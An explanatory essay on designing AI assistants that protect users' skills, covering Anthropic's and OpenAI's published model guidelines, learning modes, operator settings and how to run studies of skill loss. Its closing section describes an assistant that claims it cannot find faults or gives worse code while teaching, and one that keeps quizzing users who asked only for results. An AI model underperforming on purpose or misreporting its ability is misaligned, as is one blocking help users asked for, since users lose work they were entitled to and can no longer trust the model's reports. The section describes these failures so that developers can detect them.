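Companies that build general-purpose assistants describe in ordinary language how the assistant should behave, then train a model to fit the description. They don't give it a formula for people's power. A designer who wants an assistant to protect what people can do will probably work the same way, and can start from the descriptions Anthropic and OpenAI have written.

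### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026 and uses it in training. Under *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should consider a user's deeper goals as well as her immediate request, respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. It shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

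Anthropic gives an example close to the programmer's case. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The situation changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for them. The programmer who lost her debugging skill never told her assistant she wanted to learn, and an assistant that saw only one request at a time would have had little evidence that depending on it was bad for her.

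Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as other idealised preferences, since a year of finished code may change what the programmer endorses.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to lecture people, doubt their ability to make informed decisions, or ask more questions than a simple task needs. Claude must make clear when it is holding back part of its help, but it needn't say why. An assistant that holds back answers in order to teach should also explain why, because users can't easily challenge a reason they don't know.

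OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to the strong form of a capability aim. But OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and it added support for agency as a default, which other instructions can change.

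In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the spec's passage on paternalism. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. So the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as her decision.

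Both companies would probably have their models give the programmer her code today. They differ more in how easily an outsider could check the result. Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgment, though it accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify. An auditor can read a conversation and see whether the assistant explained a fault or ignored a request to stop teaching, but not whether the user would, on reflection, have endorsed her reliance on the assistant.

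Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Modes for learning

The developers have also built teaching into their products as an option. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. The following month, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic gave all Claude users a learning mode it had first built for universities. All three lead the user through a problem with questions and hints. At launch, users turned the modes on from a menu and could turn them off at any time, so a student who got tired of hints could easily get the answer instead.

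Learning modes are easy to build, because a developer can make one by giving the ordinary model extra instructions, but it is much less clear that they work. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, searched the public record up to mid-2026 and found no evaluation of whether any learning mode in use improves what people learn. The guided tutor in Turkey avoided the harm done by a plain chatbot, which is encouraging, but teachers had written its hints for those particular lessons.

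Fan also reviews research suggesting that instructions alone may not produce a good tutor. Borchers and Shou found that language models only marginally reproduced a mature tutoring system's ability to adapt to each student. The model that best followed instructions tended to give overly direct feedback. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues compared direct feedback, questions that prompted students to reflect, and a mixture of the two. Students who got direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work of those who got only questions, and the mixture did best. Many beginners evidently didn't know how to act on a reflective question.

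In a more promising design, the person does the task and the AI comments on the attempt. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise empathic communication this way, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Debugging may be different, but an assistant could use the same approach by letting the programmer propose a cause for a fault and then telling her what that cause doesn't explain.

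### Whether help or teaching comes first

Most people will never open a menu to find a learning mode, so an assistant's default behavior matters more than its learning mode. A developer can choose from at least four defaults.

| Default | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | It is what the user asked for, and the fastest | A trainee may learn little from it |
| Finished answer with a short explanation | It costs a hurried user a few seconds | It is easy to skip |
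| Hint first, answer on request | The user gets some practice | A poor hint can teach less than a well-explained answer |
| User tries first, then the assistant comments | The user does the thinking | It is slow, and a beginner may have nothing to try |

The strongest practical objection to the last two is that users will leave. If one assistant makes the programmer guess where the bug is and another fixes it at once, she may well switch, and then the first teaches her nothing.

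In an invented example, 1,000 trainees use an assistant, and anyone who leaves switches to a rival that supplies code and teaches nothing. If the assistant gives short explanations, 50 people leave and the other 950 each gain 2 points on a test of unaided skill, for a total of 1,900. If it gives hints first, those who stay gain 5 points each. The total gain is therefore larger with hints as long as more than 380 trainees stay, meaning fewer than 62% leave.

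A company that lost 62% of its users probably wouldn't keep the default for long. The people who left might also be those who found the work hardest and had the most to gain. This is a further reason to prefer finished answers with short explanations for adults who have chosen the product themselves. A demanding default is easier to keep when a school or hospital chooses the product and has its own reasons for wanting people to practise.

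### Who can change the setting

Both companies set outer limits on how their models behave. Businesses that build products on a model can adjust it within those limits, and users can adjust it further within whatever the business allows. Anthropic calls these businesses operators, and lets them stop users from changing some settings.

A hospital could use this power to lock a setting that makes junior doctors diagnose before they see the software's answer, so that tired doctors can't turn off a rule that protects patients. But a software company could use the same power to make its programmers' assistant supply code without explanations, because explanations take time to read. In Caosun and Aral's model, a manager who makes that choice leaves the worker worse off than she would be without AI.

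Anthropic forbids operators to turn Claude against users' basic interests, and by default Claude must tell users what it can't help with. It is debatable whether slowly losing a skill damages a basic interest. A developer could settle the matter more directly by letting operators require practice if they show users the reason, but not letting them turn off explanations that users ask for. Employers might object that they pay for both the assistant and their employees' time, but they could still limit how much working time goes to lessons, as they do with other training.

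The developer also has to decide how firmly the assistant should hold users to their earlier requests, for example when the programmer asks it to let her look for a fault before it shows her the fix. Under the Model Spec, later instructions override earlier ones from the same person. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse. If she then asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check with her once and place the order if she confirms, but it should order cupcakes for her child's class without checking.

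thezvi thinks people should be able to tie themselves more tightly than that, at least by making an earlier rule considerably harder to undo. Some users would welcome it. A programmer could choose a rule that she can cancel only with a day's notice, for example. But the developer shouldn't choose this for her, and it should leave a way out for emergencies.

### When to ask, and when to get on with it

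An assistant that knows whether the user wants to learn doesn't need to ask. Otherwise it has to weigh the nuisance of a question against the harm of guessing wrong. Let q be the probability that the user wants to learn. Suppose the loss is 4 units if the assistant gives finished code to a learner, 3 if it teaches someone who only wants the job done, and 1 if it asks a question. If it doesn't ask, its expected loss is 4q for giving the code and 3(1 − q) for teaching, and its best guess is whichever is smaller. Asking is worthwhile when both are above 1, which happens when q is between 25% and 67%.

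If the assistant remembers the answer for the next twenty requests, the burden of the question is only 0.05 per request. Asking is then worthwhile for any q between about 1% and 98%. So it is reasonable to ask a question once every few months even if it would be irritating every day.

Some events between those occasions should raise q enough to justify asking her. She might paste in what looks like an exercise, ask about the same kind of bug for the third time in a week, or ask why a fix worked. None of these proves that she wants a lesson. An experienced programmer, for example, may ask why a fix worked to make sure that it did.

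The assistant should do the task without asking when the user has said she only wants the result, when a customer is waiting, or when the job is routine work she has already shown she can do. The same applies to the gardener's tax return, once she has said she doesn't want to learn about tax, and to requests from automated systems with nobody at the other end to teach.

A remembered answer can become outdated or be applied to the wrong task. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec that could help with this. When a user compares job offers, the model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The programmer's assistant could similarly mention that she asked in March for help learning to debug, point to the faulty part of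 the program, and offer the full fix if she prefers it. She could then correct the assistant with one word, without having to answer a series of questions first.

### Why usage data can't settle it

Once the assistant is in use, the developer will have plenty of data about conversations and ratings, but hardly any about what people can do without it. Fan distinguishes people who use a skill they already have from people who are still forming one. The same person can do both, as when an experienced programmer learns a new library. Usage data come mostly from skilled work, while controlled experiments on learning mostly involve students and beginners, and rarely include more than about a thousand people.

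In published usage data covering more than four million conversations, Anthropic classified roughly 57% as people working with Claude and 43% as people handing work over. In another report, on 574,740 student conversations, Anthropic put nearly half in a category where students give an instruction and take the result with little further engagement. These figures don't measure lost learning, because a student who asks for an answer may check every line of it, while another may keep asking for hints until one gives the answer away. Fan therefore separates the kind of help a system is set to give from the thinking a person does.

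Adding grades doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Fan analysed data on 181 university students whose conversations with an assistant could be matched to their marks. The students scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, so the difference in scores didn't isolate the effect of AI. Some platforms with built-in assessment provide better evidence. In records from competitive programming, people whose practice suggested that AI was replacing their own work made smaller gains in skill, while those who used it alongside their own work showed no such shortfall. This is still a correlation, since people chose how to practise.

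A developer can also measure the wrong ability. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos recalls working on a system that suggested antidepressants for patients whose earlier drugs had failed. It didn't make doctors' choices more accurate. The doctors eventually realised that it was drawing their attention away from the patient, and that they did most good by talking through the options so that patients were invested in the treatment. Testing how well those doctors chose drugs without the system would not have measured that skill.

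### Testing people without the tool

A better study would begin by choosing the capability, then test people on it before they get the assistant. For trainee programmers it could run like this:

1. Give everyone a supervised debugging test without AI.
2. Randomly assign them different kinds of help from the same underlying model. Fan proposes comparing answers, hints, feedback on an attempt, and an evaluation of an attempt.
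3. Let them work normally for several months, and record, with their consent, which parts of the thinking they do.
4. Test them again without AI, on things they worked on weeks earlier.
5. Include faults of a kind they haven't met before.

The delay matters because people can do well straight after practice on things they soon forget, and the problems need to be new because someone can memorise a repair without understanding the fault. If the programmers' job will include checking AI-written code, the study should also plant errors in such code and count how many they catch. It would also be worth retesting those who do badly after two weeks of practice, to see how quickly the skill returns.

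Comparing kinds of help shows which assistant is better for skill, but all of them could still be harming it. The test at the start helps detect this, but trainees normally improve over several months, so those who improve a little may still have learned less than they would have without AI. Measuring that difference requires a group without AI, which few companies would keep for long. A company that introduces the assistant one team at a time, in random order, could use the teams still waiting for it as the comparison group.

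For step 3, Fan suggests recording who does the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting in each exchange. A language model could label thousands of conversations this way, but people should check a sample of its labels. In one of Fan's pilots, two people sorted 100 job tasks by the kind of thinking involved and agreed well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting the tasks by their first verb alone scored 0.49 against the human labels.

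Records that link someone's conversations to her test results would also interest her manager. Fan wants researchers, not the people who give grades, to control these records, and wants participants to be able to leave without a penalty. For employees, that has to mean that no result reaches whoever decides their pay.

### Testing the model without people

A study that lasts months is too slow to run on every update. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, is a faster test in which language models write messages from imaginary users and another model scores an assistant's replies. It covers six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. The researchers tested 20 assistants and found low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models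 did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

Newer models have replaced those assistants, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. A developer can run such a test before a release and find out within hours whether an update has made the assistant stop explaining its fixes. The developer can also compare two sets of instructions on the same messages, which is impossible with real users.

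The trainee in such a test is imaginary, though, so nobody learns anything. A real trainee may skip the explanation at the end of the workday or forget it by the following week. The scoring model's standards for good teaching may also be wrong, so it could give high marks to an assistant that asks many thoughtful questions but leaves real beginners confused.

The two methods can support each other. Suppose a long study finds that trainees who use a particular assistant keep their skill. If the next version gets nearly the same scores on the model-only test, the finding probably still applies. If the scores change a lot, the developer should stop citing the old study until it has tested people again.

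### How many people a study needs

Researchers often report a difference between two groups as d, the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a d of 0.20 is a gap of 3 points. The usual approximation for comparing two equal groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

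The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means a study of this size would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

| Effect (d) | Gap in points, if the standard deviation is 15 | People per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 11 | 29 | Shen and Tamkin's programmers |
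| 0.42 | 6 | 89 | Liu and colleagues' volunteers |
| 0.27 | 4 | 216 | Contractor and Reyes's students |
| 0.20 | 3 | 393 | A modest effect in everyday use |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 1,570 | A small one |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. A developer that planned its study around Shen and Tamkin's result would recruit 58 people in total. If the true effect size in everyday use were 0.20, that study would detect it about 12% of the time.

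A study with 29 people in each group that finds no difference in skill can't rule out a loss of half a standard deviation, because the margin of error on d is about 0.51 either way. With 393 per group, the margin is about 0.14. Before accepting a claim that an assistant doesn't harm skill, a buyer should ask how large a loss the study could have missed.

A study would probably need more than 393 people per group. Trainees in the same class or team resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. If classes have 25 people and 5% of the variation in scores lies between classes, the required number rises by a factor of 2.2, to about 865 per group. If one person in five drops out, each group has to start with about 1,080. If only half the people offered a teaching mode use it, an effect of 0.20 on those who do averages 0.10 across the group, which quadruples the required number.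 Fan recommends planning for effects between 0.1 and 0.2, with samples in the thousands.

To detect a difference in response between two equal-sized groups, such as beginners and experts, a study also needs about four times as many people as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size. That is expensive for a university but fairly cheap for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the company has less reason to look for these differences. Elena Glassman, who founded a research centre at Harvard with Gajos and others, told the Harvard Gazette that products can feel magical when they speed people up, whether or not they make them better in the long term. She thinks universities are uniquely placed to study which designs support people over time. Universities would need companies' help to run studies at this scale, and could reasonably insist on publishing whatever they found.

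### Signs that the aim has gone wrong

An assistant can fail even when average unaided scores improve. Developers and buyers should watch for four problems in particular.

- Needless quizzing. The assistant keeps testing people who have said they only want the result. It shows up in conversations as repeated requests to get on with it, and as people who leave straight after a question. A developer can count how often the assistant asks again after a clear answer.
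- Withheld answers. The assistant claims it can't find a fault, or gives worse code than it could. To detect this, give the same faults to the same model with its teaching instructions removed. If it solves 95% of them then, but says it is stuck on 30% of them when it is supposed to be teaching, it is probably pretending.
- Teaching to the test. People improve on whatever the developer measures and on nothing else. If trainees go from 40% to 70% on familiar kinds of fault but only from 40% to 42% on new ones, they have learned a set of repairs. This becomes more likely if the developer also trains the assistant on the scores. An outside body should write the test, keep it secret and change it regularly.
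- Lower use by the people who need help most. Fan cites a study of an openly available learning tool whose users were disproportionately students who already had good support.

A teaching mode can widen the gap between strong and weak trainees even if it helps all its users equally, and an evaluation that covers only those users will miss this. Suppose a company offers the mode to 100 strong trainees and 100 weak ones, and those who use it gain 5 points while the rest gain nothing. If 90 of the strong trainees use it but only 20 of the weak ones do, the company can report an average gain of 5 points among users. But the average gain is 4.5 points across all the strong trainees and 1 point across all the weak ones, so the gap between the groups has grown by 3.5 points. To detect this, the company would also have to test the people who never turned the mode on and those who had stopped using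 the assistant.
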